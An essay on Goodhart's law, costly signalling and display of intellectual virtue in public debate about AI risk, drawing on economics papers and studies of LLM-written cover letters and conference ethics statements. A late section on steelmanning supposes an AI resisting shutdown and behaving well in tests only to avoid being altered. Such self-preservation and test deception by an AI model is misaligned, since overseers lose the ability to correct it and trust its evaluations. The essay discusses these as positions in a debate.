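*Causal* Goodhart occurs when people raise the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, someone who wants to be taller, and notices that basketball players are tall, might take up basketball. Similarly, an editor who notices that good columnists mention the limits of their arguments might require a paragraph on limits in every column. Every column will then have one, but most of the columnists will think as they did before. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar hypothetical example from machine learning, in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers run long. A scoring system may then learn to favour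 length, and selecting answers by that score makes them longer without making them better.

Some people who discuss AI risk have noticed this in themselves. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the natural state is goodhart* describes the pull towards words that sound "rational" in the rationalist community, a loose movement devoted to better reasoning whose members have long worried about AI. The post's author had picked up the habit of using two terms from probability theory, "priors" (what one believes before new evidence) and "updates" (how the evidence changes those beliefs), and points out that the words don't make anyone better at finding the truth. The post allows that vocabulary might shape thought a little, which would weaken the point but not refute it. The same could be true of the editor's rule, if having to write about limits made some columnists look for them.

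The fourth variant is *adversarial*, and Garrabrant thinks it is the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Someone learns what the proxy is and exploits it, as when aspiring professional basketball players lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In the first, the exploiters already have a goal of their own. For example, a lobbyist who wants lighter or heavier AI regulation learns that journalists trust people who concede a point, and opens every article with a concession. In the second, which they call the cobra effect, the reward itself creates the goal. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The equivalent in a debate would be a blogger whose most popular post was an admission of error, and who then takes rash positions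 in order to renounce them later.

People can drift into this behaviour without the scheming that "adversarial" suggests. The blog post *the natural state is goodhart* gives a first-hand account of advising a mentor, who agreed to snap her fingers whenever she heard something useful. The adviser soon noticed an urge to say whatever would produce a snap, which was no longer quite the same as trying to solve the problem. Another post, *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, considers people who use agreement as their main sign of good reasoning. They reward yes-men, who agree easily because they have few settled beliefs. But a well-meaning manager can also find that people agree more when he stands up and speaks forcefully, and conclude that this is good communication. In the terms used earlier, the yes-men's agreement may be a gamed marker, while the agreement the manager wins is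 only a performed one.

Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret where possible, for instance by not telling employees which figures their boss looks at. Audiences can hardly hide what they reward, because they applaud in public and social media platforms display the number of likes.

### When a display costs enough to inform

"I could be wrong" is an example of *cheap talk*, a statement that takes no effort and carries no penalty, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can be informative between people who want the same thing. A researcher who tells her co-author which of their results she trusts least has no reason to mislead him, since both will be embarrassed if the result proves wrong. Cheap talk is less informative when every speaker wants the listener to reach the same conclusion. Careful and careless commentators both want the audience to think they are careful, and both can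 easily say "I could be wrong", so the audience can't learn much from hearing it.

A *costly signal* gets round this problem because it costs more for people who lack the quality than for those who have it. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) sets out the idea with employers who can't tell how productive an applicant is before hiring. In his example, less productive workers produce 1 unit and more productive workers produce 2, and employers pay them accordingly if they can tell them apart. Education doesn't raise anyone's output in the example, but each unit of it costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker ½. Spence counts time and psychological strain as costs, as well as money.

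Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A worker who is half as productive as a good worker nets 1 without the education and 2 − *y* with it, after the cost of education, so he skips it if *y* is more than 1. A good worker nets 2 − *y*/2 with it, so he gets it if *y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups perfectly and confirms employers' belief that education shows productivity.

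In a public debate, the equivalent condition is that the reward for a display must be greater than the effort it takes careful speakers and less than the effort it takes careless ones. A difference in effort isn't enough. Suppose the reward for appearing open-minded is worth 10 units of effort to any speaker. The display takes careful speakers 2 units, since they have already read the other side, and careless speakers 6, since they still have to read it. Careful speakers gain 8 by displaying and careless speakers gain 4, so both groups do it and the audience can't use the display to tell them apart.

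With a check added, there is a 30 percent chance that someone will test whether the display reflects real care, by asking a follow-up question or looking up what the speaker wrote last year, and a speaker who fails loses 20. Careless speakers always fail, so their expected loss is 6 + 0.3 × 20 = 12, which is more than the reward. Careful speakers fail one check in ten, so their expected loss is 2 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 20 = 2.6. Only careful speakers now display, so the audience can trust the display. Much of the appeal of bets and dated forecasts comes from the checks that accompany them.

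The arrangement can fail if the reward rises or if careless speakers are coached. If the debate becomes more prominent and the reward rises from 10 to 15, it will exceed careless speakers' expected cost of 12, and the audience would need to check more than 45 percent of displays to deter them again. If coaching teaches careless speakers to pass half the checks, their expected cost falls to 9, and the display becomes worthwhile for them even at the old reward.

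Spence also noted that a characteristic may signal one kind of ability but not another. For example, one of Levy's long threads is evidence of intelligence but not of open-mindedness.

Employers in Spence's model find out how productive people are after hiring them, and they change what they pay for education if it no longer goes with productivity. Someone who listens to arguments about AI catastrophe and trusts a commentator because of a hedge may never learn whether the commentator was careful. The hedge's reliability as a sign of care could fall from 73 percent to 44 percent without the listener noticing. Audiences may therefore keep rewarding a marker long after employers would have stopped paying for it.

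### People who are good at gaming

Spence's signal works because one quality, productivity, determines how much money and effort education takes for a person. Speakers in a debate also differ in how well they can put on a display. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, study what happens when both differences matter. Everyone has a "natural action", what they would do if nobody were judging them, and a "gaming ability", how easily they can do more than that. In their 2020 slides, gaming ability covers skill at manipulation, how much a person gains from succeeding, and willingness to cheat. An observer who sees only the final behaviour can't tell how much of it comes from the natural action and how much from gaming ability.

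On the earlier panel, Ines would hedge six times an hour and Victor twice if nobody cared about hedging. Both want the audience's approval, but Victor is three times as good at getting it. When the audience begins to reward hedging a little, Ines adds one hedge and Victor adds three, so she hedges seven times and he hedges five. When the reward doubles, they add two and six, and both hedge eight times. When it triples, Victor overtakes her by eleven to nine. An audience that ranks them by hedging now gets the order wrong, though the same ranking was right when the reward was small.

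The main result of *Muddled Information* is that as the stakes rise, behaviour reveals more about how well people can game a marker and less about what they are naturally like. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted this result under the heading *The dark side of the internet, in a nutshell?* It helps to explain why a marker can work well for years in a small field and fail when the field becomes famous.

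In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), the same two economists ask how an observer should respond. They write the behaviour the observer sees as

x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the behaviour is to manipulate, and β is how much weight the observer gives it. The observer's own trust in the marker, β, is part of what corrupts it. Before anyone games the marker, the right weight is 1. In their illustration, an observer who keeps adjusting to people's latest behaviour might settle at about 0.7. But the best weight is lower still, at perhaps 0.6, because trusting the marker less gives people less reason to game it.

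The errors are easiest to compare in a simple case, where m equals 1 and natural behaviour and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally. Suppose the observer's average squared error is 100 if he ignores the marker. If he gives it full weight, his error is zero when nobody reacts but 100 when everybody does, which is no better than ignoring it. The weight he would reach by constant adjustment cuts the error to 32, and the best weight, which is lower, cuts it to 29. The extra gain is small here, but Frankel and Kartik show that it can be very large in other cases.

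Holding back takes discipline, because once speakers game the marker less, it deserves more weight than the observer is giving it (0.75 in their illustration). He will be tempted to trust it more, which would start the gaming again. A large podcast or a newspaper's opinion page might resist, because speakers adapt to what it rewards. A single listener has no such influence, so if he trusts hedges less than the evidence justifies, he makes worse judgements without changing how anyone hedges.

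Audiences usually see several markers at once. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) analyses how to combine several features of a person into one score when the person can, with some effort, distort each of them. The most accurate rule gives some features less weight than they seem to deserve, to discourage distortion, and gives others more to compensate. In a debate about AI, that might mean giving less weight to a speaker's tone and more to what happened when somebody found a mistake in her work.

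Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, show that making a marker harder to fake can increase gaming. This happens where evaluations set something like a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, and most of the variation in the measure comes from gaming. A partial clean-up then raises the market's trust in the measure more than it raises the difficulty of gaming it, so the incentive to cheat grows. Where evaluations fill a fixed number of places by rank, they find that a clean-up never has this effect. A commentator's general reputation is more like a price, since it grows as people trust her more, while seats on an expert panel are more like ranked places. If the result carries over, a somewhat stricter standard for hedging would be safer for choosing the panel than for deciding whom to admire.

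### Speakers who can afford to leave it out

In the cases so far, the best speakers have always had at least as much reason to display as everyone else. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002) explain in *Too cool for school?* why the best sometimes have less reason. For example, mediocre students answer a teacher's easy questions but the best students are embarrassed to, and families with old money find it vulgar when the newly rich flaunt theirs. The economists call this *countersignalling*, which means leaving out a signal to show that one doesn't need it.

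Their example is a job interview. Applicants have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 and 900 to an employer, and low and high types are equally common. Medium and high types had good grades at school and can mention them for free. Low types would have to lie, at a cost of at least 300. The interviewer will also hear from a former boss, who recommends all the high types, none of the low types and half the medium ones.

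If interviewers believe that only medium types mention their grades, a medium applicant who mentions hers gets 700. If she keeps quiet, interviewers take her for a high type when the boss recommends her and for a low type when he doesn't, which averages 650, so she mentions her grades. A high applicant knows that the boss will recommend him, so he keeps quiet and gets 900 instead of 700. The interviewers' belief is therefore correct. It remains correct even if the boss wrongly recommends a quarter of the low types and fails to recommend a quarter of the high ones, although high types then expect 712.5 from keeping quiet, only 12.5 more than from mentioning their grades.

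People can learn to do this. In a 1995 experiment, Feltovich and colleagues had subjects play two versions of a signalling game. In one version the receiver saw only the signal, and in the other the receiver also got some noisy information about the sender. Subjects at first played both versions in almost the same way. High types then learned to leave out the signal much of the time in the version with extra information, but almost never did so in the other.

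A crank might therefore make a blunt statement about AI, such as "This will kill us" or "This is science fiction", because he has never doubted himself, while a celebrated researcher might make the same statement because her reputation already protects her from looking like a crank and caveats would make her sound like an anxious junior colleague. Eminent people need not countersignal, though. The theory also allows outcomes in which the best people signal like everyone else, and Geoffrey Hinton, who has little left to prove, told the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. Yann LeCun's estimate of effectively zero doesn't show that he is countersignalling either, since he may just be sure.

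Countersignalling depends on the audience having some other source of information, and non-experts have the least. Specialists who know the celebrated researcher's work can read her bluntness as confidence, but a newcomer who hears two blunt people can't tell them apart. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2020) find something similar in a job market where some firms judge workers better than others. Some of the best workers choose not to signal, and the better-informed firms hire them. A non-expert who chooses advisers by their displays may, like the less-informed firms, miss some of the best people.

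### Audiences that reward different things

Unlike the examples so far, the AI debate has several audiences with different tastes, and some of them don't want hedging at all. In an essay from Boston University's Mind and Morality Lab, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues describe the pressures on both sides. They quote Sam Altman's statement that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI" (AI that matches people's general abilities) and Elon Musk's that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026. They advise readers to discount predictions from people who stand to gain if others believe them, though they don't accuse these people of lying. Investors and recruits have obvious reasons to prefer a confident founder to one who says the project might fail.

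The essay is mainly a criticism of the opposite camp. Kumar and colleagues argue that being against AI has become an "identity signal" of moral seriousness and solidarity among intellectuals, artists and academics on the left. They say that people gain status by repeating the criticisms more loudly and risk a pile-on if they dissent. They think this helps weak arguments spread, such as the claim that an individual's use of chatbots does serious harm to the environment. They don't measure these social rewards, and they acknowledge that exposing people's motives doesn't refute their arguments. The essay also contains markers of intellectual virtue. Kumar and colleagues present it as an adversarial collaboration between people who disagree, and they end with a list of better arguments against AI. These markers will also win approval from readers who like to see both sides.

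A hedge is better evidence of care when the speaker loses something by making it. Suppose a speaker at a rally against AI will lose applause she values at 4 if she admits that one popular argument is weak. If she is careful, her discomfort at overstating her case is 6 on the same scale, so she makes the admission. A careless speaker's discomfort is only 1, so she keeps quiet. The admission therefore lets the audience tell them apart, as education does in Spence's example. At a seminar that admires admissions, both speakers would make it, and the audience couldn't tell which one was careful. Likewise, a company founder's doubt is better evidence of care when she volunteers it to investors than when she does so on a podcast about AI safety.

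Recordings complicate this because they carry a remark from one audience to another. According to the abstract of *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik find that showing people's actions to additional observers can make those actions less informative to the original observers. If a laboratory starts posting its internal seminars online, its researchers have a reason to impress the public or avoid alarming it. The new viewers learn something, but colleagues in the room may learn less from what the researchers say about their doubts.

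Recordings do let listeners compare what a speaker told investors in March with what she told safety researchers in April. If she sounded certain in March and full of doubt in April, and nothing relevant happened in between, her hedges probably reflect the two audiences more than how she thinks.

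## When a rewarded display becomes empty and when it improves practice

A display can also lose its value because a new tool makes it easy for everyone to produce. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have done this to several kinds of writing since late 2022. A commentator can now ask one for the best case against her own view, or for a humbler version of her draft, and get the text in seconds. Economists have measured what happened in one online market where people had used writing to show effort. The website that hosts it logs almost everything its users do.

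### Cover letters after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) studies Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. Galdin and Silbert had a language model score about 1.6 million of the proposals from 0 to 18. The score depended most on tailoring, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job post, and less on general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. Applicants who used nearly the same text in another application got no credit for tailoring.

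Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher on a proposal (roughly the typical gap between a proposal and the average one) improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers paid more for tailoring, but not measurably more for good English or tone. They had reason to value tailoring, because applicants who took longer between opening the job post and applying (about a minute and a half on average, by the website's records) wrote more tailored proposals and, when hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

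By the spring of 2024, the same improvement was worth about $15, and a high score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Freelancer.com had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and applicants who spent longer on them got lower scores. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals hadn't all become alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but not whether its author would do good work. The time an applicant spent still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers couldn't see it.

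Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the writing tool itself, using 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in an application matched those in the job post. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52 percent. The drop appeared within the first month and was larger for employers with recent hiring experience. Applicants who still read every job post and wrote their own letters also got less credit for tailoring, because employers couldn't tell their letters from those written with the tool.

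Employers turned instead to applicants' past work on the site, and the correlation between reputation scores and callbacks rose by 22 percent. Relying on records is sensible when letters take little effort to write, but it favours people who already have a record. If audiences for the AI debate did the same, they would find it harder to notice a good newcomer.

The extent of the damage to hiring is less clear. Galdin and Silbert modeled the market using data from before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of applicants 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. Real proposals kept some of their value, so these figures describe a more extreme case than what occurred. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months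 after the launch. That doesn't contradict the simulation's main result, because the number of people hired can stay the same while less able applicants get more of the jobs.

### Polished prose in science

Scientists have long treated good writing as a rough sign of good research. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still is in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) from 2018 to mid-2024. They used word patterns in the abstracts to estimate which papers a language model had helped to write. They measured writing complexity by sentence and word length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough measure of quality.

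Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of a model's help, but less likely if they did. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference, using reviewers' scores in place of publication.

In the earlier example of the 100 commentators, hedging only became a weaker sign of careful thinking. Complex prose became a bad sign, but only within one group of papers. For a reader who can't tell which papers had help, complex prose mostly just becomes a weaker sign.

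Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown what caused the reversal. Researchers with weak results may rely on a model more heavily than others. The detection method also almost certainly misses authors who thoroughly rewrite the model's text, so careless use is probably overrepresented among the papers it detects.

Elegant English was a flawed sign of merit, because it takes more work for someone who grew up speaking Korean, however good her research is. Scientists produced more papers after they began using language models, and the increase was largest where English had probably been an obstacle. It was between 43 and 89 percent, depending on the archive, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and between 24 and 46 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. When a display becomes easy to produce, audiences lose some information about merit,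 but they also stop penalising people who lacked only the skill to produce it. Something similar could happen in arguments about AI risk, where a style full of "priors" and percentages comes easily to people who learned it at university or on certain forums. Kusumegi and colleagues worry, though, that editors who can no longer judge papers by their prose will rely on the author's institution instead, which could hurt the same outsiders.

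### The impact statements at NeurIPS

A display can become empty even when nobody uses a language model to produce it. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. Writing one makes researchers appear willing to look for faults in their own work. But the conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and it gave researchers with theoretical papers a sentence they could use to say they foresaw no consequences.

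Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, and the shortest statements read "Not applicable". Researchers effectively opted out in about 10 percent of all papers and a quarter of theory papers. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. A short statement isn't always careless, since a researcher writing a proof about optimisation may have nothing useful to say about society.

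*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) is a close reading of 300 of the statements. Some listed only benefits. Others listed benefits and then added a brief caveat. One paper on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), for example, closed by admitting that any such method might have military uses. Other statements repeated the sentence the conference had offered. The military caveat is true of every paper on reinforcement learning, just as "I could be wrong" is true of every speaker, so readers learn little from either about the person who wrote it.

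Ashurst and colleagues partly blame incentives, because the conference set no standard of quality and authors gained little by writing more thorough statements. They cite a survey in which the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half spent less than one. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that asked authors whether they had discussed possible negative effects.

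Although some authors met the requirement with a copied sentence, others gave it real thought. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use, and this analysis was some authors' main contribution to the paper. In the survey, which had only 50 respondents, 16 percent said they had sought outside help, and some supporters of the requirement said the thinking had been the most valuable part.

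The more recent *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed researchers after the reward stopped. Reviewers at ICLR can flag a paper for ethical concerns, and authors can reply before the reviewers settle on their scores. The study found later public versions of 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn.

| What authors changed in response to the ethical concern | Papers |
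|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 |
| Mainly how they framed or discussed it | 153 |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 |

Only 17 percent had changed the research itself, for instance by removing identifying details from data or asking for consent. Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers and found that authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores. They then left those concessions out of the next version, which would probably go to new reviewers who didn't know about them.

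The counts may understate the effect of ethics flags because they omit projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. The finding about concessions rests on the 25 histories and three interviews. An author might also drop a concession because she decided on reflection that the reviewer was wrong. Even so, this is the closest of these cases to a public argument, because it shows what happens to a concession when the speaker moves to an audience that never heard it. Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences require authors to disclose earlier flags when they resubmit.

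### Steelmen, hedges and concessions on request

A written steelman is the most like a tailored cover letter of the markers that matter in arguments about AI, because writing either one used to require reading. As with education in Spence's model, the work deterred the people who would have found it hardest, so a fair summary of the opposing case was some evidence that its author knew that case. A summary is no longer evidence of this if anyone can get one from a chatbot in minutes.

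Hedges were weaker evidence to begin with, because anyone could write "I could be wrong" in two seconds, and a model saves little effort. Concessions are an intermediate case. A model can suggest a point to concede and phrase the concession gracefully, but if the point matters, the speaker still weakens her own case and may annoy her allies, even if a model wrote the words.

These are inferences, since the studies of cover letters and preprints didn't measure hedges, steelmen or concessions. The comparison is also weak in several places. More than 99.9 percent of the applications in Galdin and Silbert's sample came from people who had never worked for the employer. A well-known researcher who argues about AI has years of articles and interviews behind her, and listeners who know them depend less on her latest essay to judge her. The comparison fits an anonymous social media account much better.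 Much of the debate is also spoken, and a guest on a live programme can't send each question to a chatbot, though he can rehearse with one beforehand.

A more basic difference is that an accurate summary of an opposing argument helps readers whoever wrote it, whereas a cover letter's tailoring was useful mainly as evidence about the applicant. If a sceptic publishes a chatbot's fair account of why Eliezer Yudkowsky expects disaster, readers learn something even if the sceptic has learned nothing and deserves no credit for it.

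Audiences for the debate may also adjust more slowly than the employers on Freelancer.com did, because they rarely find out which commentators were careful. The data end in mid-2024, and language models have improved a lot since then.

Signs of a model's help don't prove that a writer was careless. Most applicants who used Freelancer.com's tool sent the draft with little or no editing, but some revised it. Cui and colleagues found that when the same applicant spent one standard deviation longer on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher. Offers are rare on the site, so this is a large difference, equal to about two thirds of the average offer rate for applications written with the tool. The researchers didn't show that editing caused the offers, since applicants may edit more when a job suits them.

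### In defence of showing off

Some philosophers think that displays made for reputation do more good than harm. Their arguments concern moral virtue signalling, but parts carry over to intellectual virtues. As Fanciullo and Hill summarise it, Levy's defence has three parts. First, when many people confidently express a moral judgement, others gain some evidence that it is right. Second, signals help people find trustworthy partners. Third, signallers needn't be hypocrites, just as worshippers needn't be, even if religious rituals exist because of what they signal.

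The first part applies poorly here. Ten panellists who all say they welcome correction give the audience no evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The second part applies better. Levy points out that people who take a moral position in public can be condemned if they later act against it. Victor, the panellist who says "I could be wrong" because podcast hosts like it, has taken such a position, and the next host can ask him when he last changed his mind. If hosts do ask such questions, he has a reason to keep an answer ready, and the easiest way to have one is to change his mind occasionally.

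In *Virtue signaling and moral progress*, Westra offers a different defence, arguing that people learn from signals what others expect of them. He uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms, in which people follow a norm, such as queuing for a bus, because they believe that most others in their group follow it and that most think everyone should. A norm can survive even if everybody privately dislikes it, as long as nobody knows that the others dislike it too.

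Westra's main historical example, taken from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, is the end of duelling among British gentlemen. Gentlemen in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries knew the moral and religious arguments against duelling and duelled anyway. In a will written the night before he died in a duel, one man asked God's pardon for the "irreligious step" he was about to take. Duelling ended when gentlemen came to see it as vulgar, and Appiah gives some of the credit to newspapers, which mocked it in comments and cartoons. Westra thinks people who condemn a bad practice to look good can help end it, because their audience learns what others will and won't respect.

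An admission of error made only for applause can still improve practice. Suppose every researcher in an AI laboratory privately thinks that people should admit failed forecasts, but believes that colleagues would see it as weakness. Then a famous member of the laboratory admits one of his own, purely because he expects applause. A junior researcher who has held back a correction for months sees that nobody thinks less of him, and publishes hers.

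Fanciullo and Hill reply that defenders such as Levy credit virtue signalling with the benefits of something broader, which they call *norm signalling*. The junior researcher needed to learn that her colleagues approve of corrections, and she could have learned it equally well from someone who didn't care about applause. Fanciullo and Hill add that rampant virtue signalling damages the evidence people normally get from one another. If the whole laboratory suspects that admissions are bids for attention, colleagues will learn less from the next admission about what the person making it believes.

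They are right that nobody learns anything from the vanity. But the famous researcher may speak because of it, just as the woman in the earlier case would not have published her failed forecast if she hadn't wanted admiration. Rewarding admissions therefore brings more of them but makes each one a little less believable, and which effect is larger varies from display to display.

A bigger problem with extending Westra's defence to intellectual virtues is that they require more than outward behaviour. The harm in duelling came from the behaviour itself, so a gentleman who stayed away from a duel only to protect his reputation still avoided that harm. But a commentator who says "I could be wrong" only to protect his reputation may be as stubborn as before. People learn norms from what they can see, which here is the phrase, and in that sense the NeurIPS authors who copied the suggested sentence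 were following the norm as they had learned it.

Westra's defence works best for displays that are useful whatever the motive. Publishing a correction is one example, because readers get the corrected figure even if the author is vain. Quoting an opponent accurately is another.

### Gaming and improvement

Both sides in this dispute can be right, because people respond to a reward in different ways. Someone can raise her score on a measure by acquiring the quality it is supposed to track, which is *improving*, or without acquiring it, which is *gaming* the measure. An applicant for a job that requires French can learn French or memorise a few impressive sentences for the interview. If she cares only about the job, she will do whichever is easier, so it is up to the employer to make learning French easier than pretending to know it.

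A careless commentator might be willing to spend up to 10 units of effort to get credit for a good steelman. He can earn it honestly by reading the other side and talking to people who hold the view, which takes 6 units, or he can bluff. If bluffing well enough to fool readers takes 8 units, he will do the reading, although his motives are no better than Victor's. If a chatbot reduces the effort of bluffing to 1 unit, he will bluff.

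Now suppose that people who hold the opposing view question him afterwards, and that a bluffer has an even chance of being exposed and losing 12. Bluffing now has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7, so he goes back to doing the reading. In the earlier example, random checks kept careless speakers from displaying at all but didn't make them any more careful. Here the commentator still displays, but he has to learn something to do it.

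A chatbot can also make honest learning easier by explaining an unfamiliar argument and answering questions about it at any hour. If that reduces the effort of real understanding from 6 to 3, exposing one bluffer in five is enough to make learning the better choice, because the effort of bluffing plus the expected penalty is 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.4. Kusumegi and colleagues found a hint of this effect in preprints. Authors who began using language models went on to cite more books and more recent work, though they may not have read the books they cited.

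If every commentator reads the other side before writing a steelman, a steelman no longer shows whether its writer was always curious or wanted credit, but a listener can rely on both kinds of writer to know the opposing case. In the hedging example, the loss of information left the listener worse off because the careless commentators had changed only their wording.

By this standard, the ethics flags at ICLR mostly rewarded the wrong thing. Rewriting a paragraph takes an afternoon, while collecting data again with proper consent can take months, and authors had little reason to satisfy those reviewers after the decision. The impact statements were easy to fake from the start. Authors who improved anyway probably wanted to, or found they had something to say once someone made them write.

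Reading the other side for one essay doesn't make it a habit. Some commentators who do it repeatedly for applause may come to enjoy it or notice that it helps them catch their mistakes, and others will stop when the applause stops. None of these studies followed people long enough to show which is more common.

### Writing down what would change one's mind

Rewarding people for saying "I could be wrong" doesn't work, because no honest work makes the phrase easier to say. Ruth, the panellist who keeps a list of findings that would change her mind, can say it no more easily than Victor can. But to write her list, she has to work out which facts her view depends on, and somebody who only wanted to look humble would have to do some of the same work.

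Conferences already ask for something like this. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reproduces the form that reviewers filled in for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It asks them to write a few questions for the authors, ideally three to five, and to reserve these for cases where, for example, the answer would probably change their view of the paper. A reviewer who follows the instruction has to separate the objections that decide her verdict from the ones that merely irritated her. The authors learn what they would have to show. If they show it and her score doesn't change, everyone who reads the exchange can see that.

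Someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe might write, "I'd halve my estimate if outside testers examined the next three generations of the most capable systems and never caught one hiding what it was doing." A sceptic might write, "I'd start to take extinction seriously if a system kept working against its developers for a month before anyone noticed." An opponent can use either condition to decide what evidence to look for, whether or not the writer was sincere.

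People can also game lists of what would change their minds. "I'd change my mind if strong evidence appeared" commits the speaker to no more than "I could be wrong" does. A condition can also be so remote that the speaker will never have to act on it, as when a pessimist promises to worry less after a century without accidents. And a chatbot will write a plausible list for anyone who asks. But a commentator who publishes a list he hasn't thought about takes a risk that he would avoid with a hedge, because one of the conditions may come true. He must then revise his view or explain in public why the condition no longer counts.

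That risk exists only if somebody keeps the list and goes back to it. A podcast host could ask each guest for one condition, read it back to check that it is specific, and invite the guest to return when the evidence comes in.

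## Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Audiences judge a commentator by how she describes other people's views, as well as by whether she says what would change her mind. *Steelmanning* means answering the strongest version of an opposing argument. Listeners follow the *principle of charity* when they take a speaker's words in the most reasonable sense the words allow. Someone passes an *ideological Turing test* by stating an opposing view so well that the people who hold it can't tell an outsider wrote it. People praise all three as fairness, but some are much easier to fake than others.

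The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011, during an argument with fellow economist Paul Krugman. Krugman had claimed that liberals can give a coherent account of what conservatives think because "people like me actually do listen", according to Matuschak's note *Ideological Turing test*. Caplan suggested testing this by having Krugman join five libertarians with doctorates in social science in a chat room. Libertarian readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a libertarian. Caplan would take the same test among liberals. He meant it for "anyone inclined to boast about his superior insight", according to the proposal quoted in Noahpinion's *Against Ideological Turing Test* (2014).

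The voters don't know which of the six is the impostor, so they can't mark him down for being an opponent. They can also ask follow-up questions, which makes it hard to pass with a memorised speech. But a voter who guesses at random will miss the impostor five times in six, so a pass means little unless there are many voters and they try hard to identify him.

### An argument about the off switch

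Suppose Ruth, the open-minded researcher from the earlier panel, says, "An AI system with almost any goal will try to stop people switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it's off." Omar, a sceptic on the same panel, wants to respond fairly.

Omar could begin by reading Ruth's sentence charitably. Taken literally, it covers chess programs, which have a goal and don't resist anything. He would assume she is talking about systems that can plan ahead and know they have an off switch. That is almost certainly what she meant, and he would only be settling an ambiguity in her words.

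Omar doubts that a machine would ever resist being turned off, so he steelmans the worry about the off switch with a reason he finds better. Hospitals and power companies might come to depend on an AI system so heavily that nobody dares to turn it off, even if the system does nothing to stop them. He answers this by proposing a law that makes such organisations keep manual backups and practise using them.

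To pass Ruth's ideological Turing test, he would have to convince her allies that he was one of them, even when writing about the parts of her view that he finds hardest to believe. He might write that a system could resist being switched off without fearing death, because it could see that being off would keep it from achieving its goals. He might add that it could behave well in tests because it had worked out that its makers would alter it if it didn't, so good test results shouldn't reassure anyone.

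Manual backups are a reasonable answer to Omar's argument but not to Ruth's, because she expects a capable system to anticipate the backups and plan around them. The audience thinks the sceptic has improved his opponent's case before answering it, but Ruth can see that he has changed the subject.

### How a steelman can be empty

Omar may not have done this deliberately. He judged strength by his own assumptions, and since he doesn't believe that machines will have goals of that kind, every version that relied on them looked weak to him. Searching more conscientiously for a strong argument only took him further from Ruth's. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and has written a lot about AI risk, complained in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views".

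People who rate the risk high can make the same substitution. A sceptic might say that today's AI systems lack something essential to intelligence. Someone worried about the risk could restate this as the supposedly stronger claim that progress will be slow, and reply with a chart of rapid progress. The chart may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the systems lack something essential.

Sometimes a speaker states the opposing argument correctly, praises it and moves on. An executive at an AI company might say, "The best argument for slowing down is that we can't yet check whether our systems have the goals we intended. I take that very seriously, and it's why responsible companies need to stay in the lead." The executive doesn't explain why the argument fails. They may have no answer to it, which is fine, but then the argument should have made some difference to their recommendation.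 A listener without technical knowledge can check for this by looking for a sentence that answers the argument.

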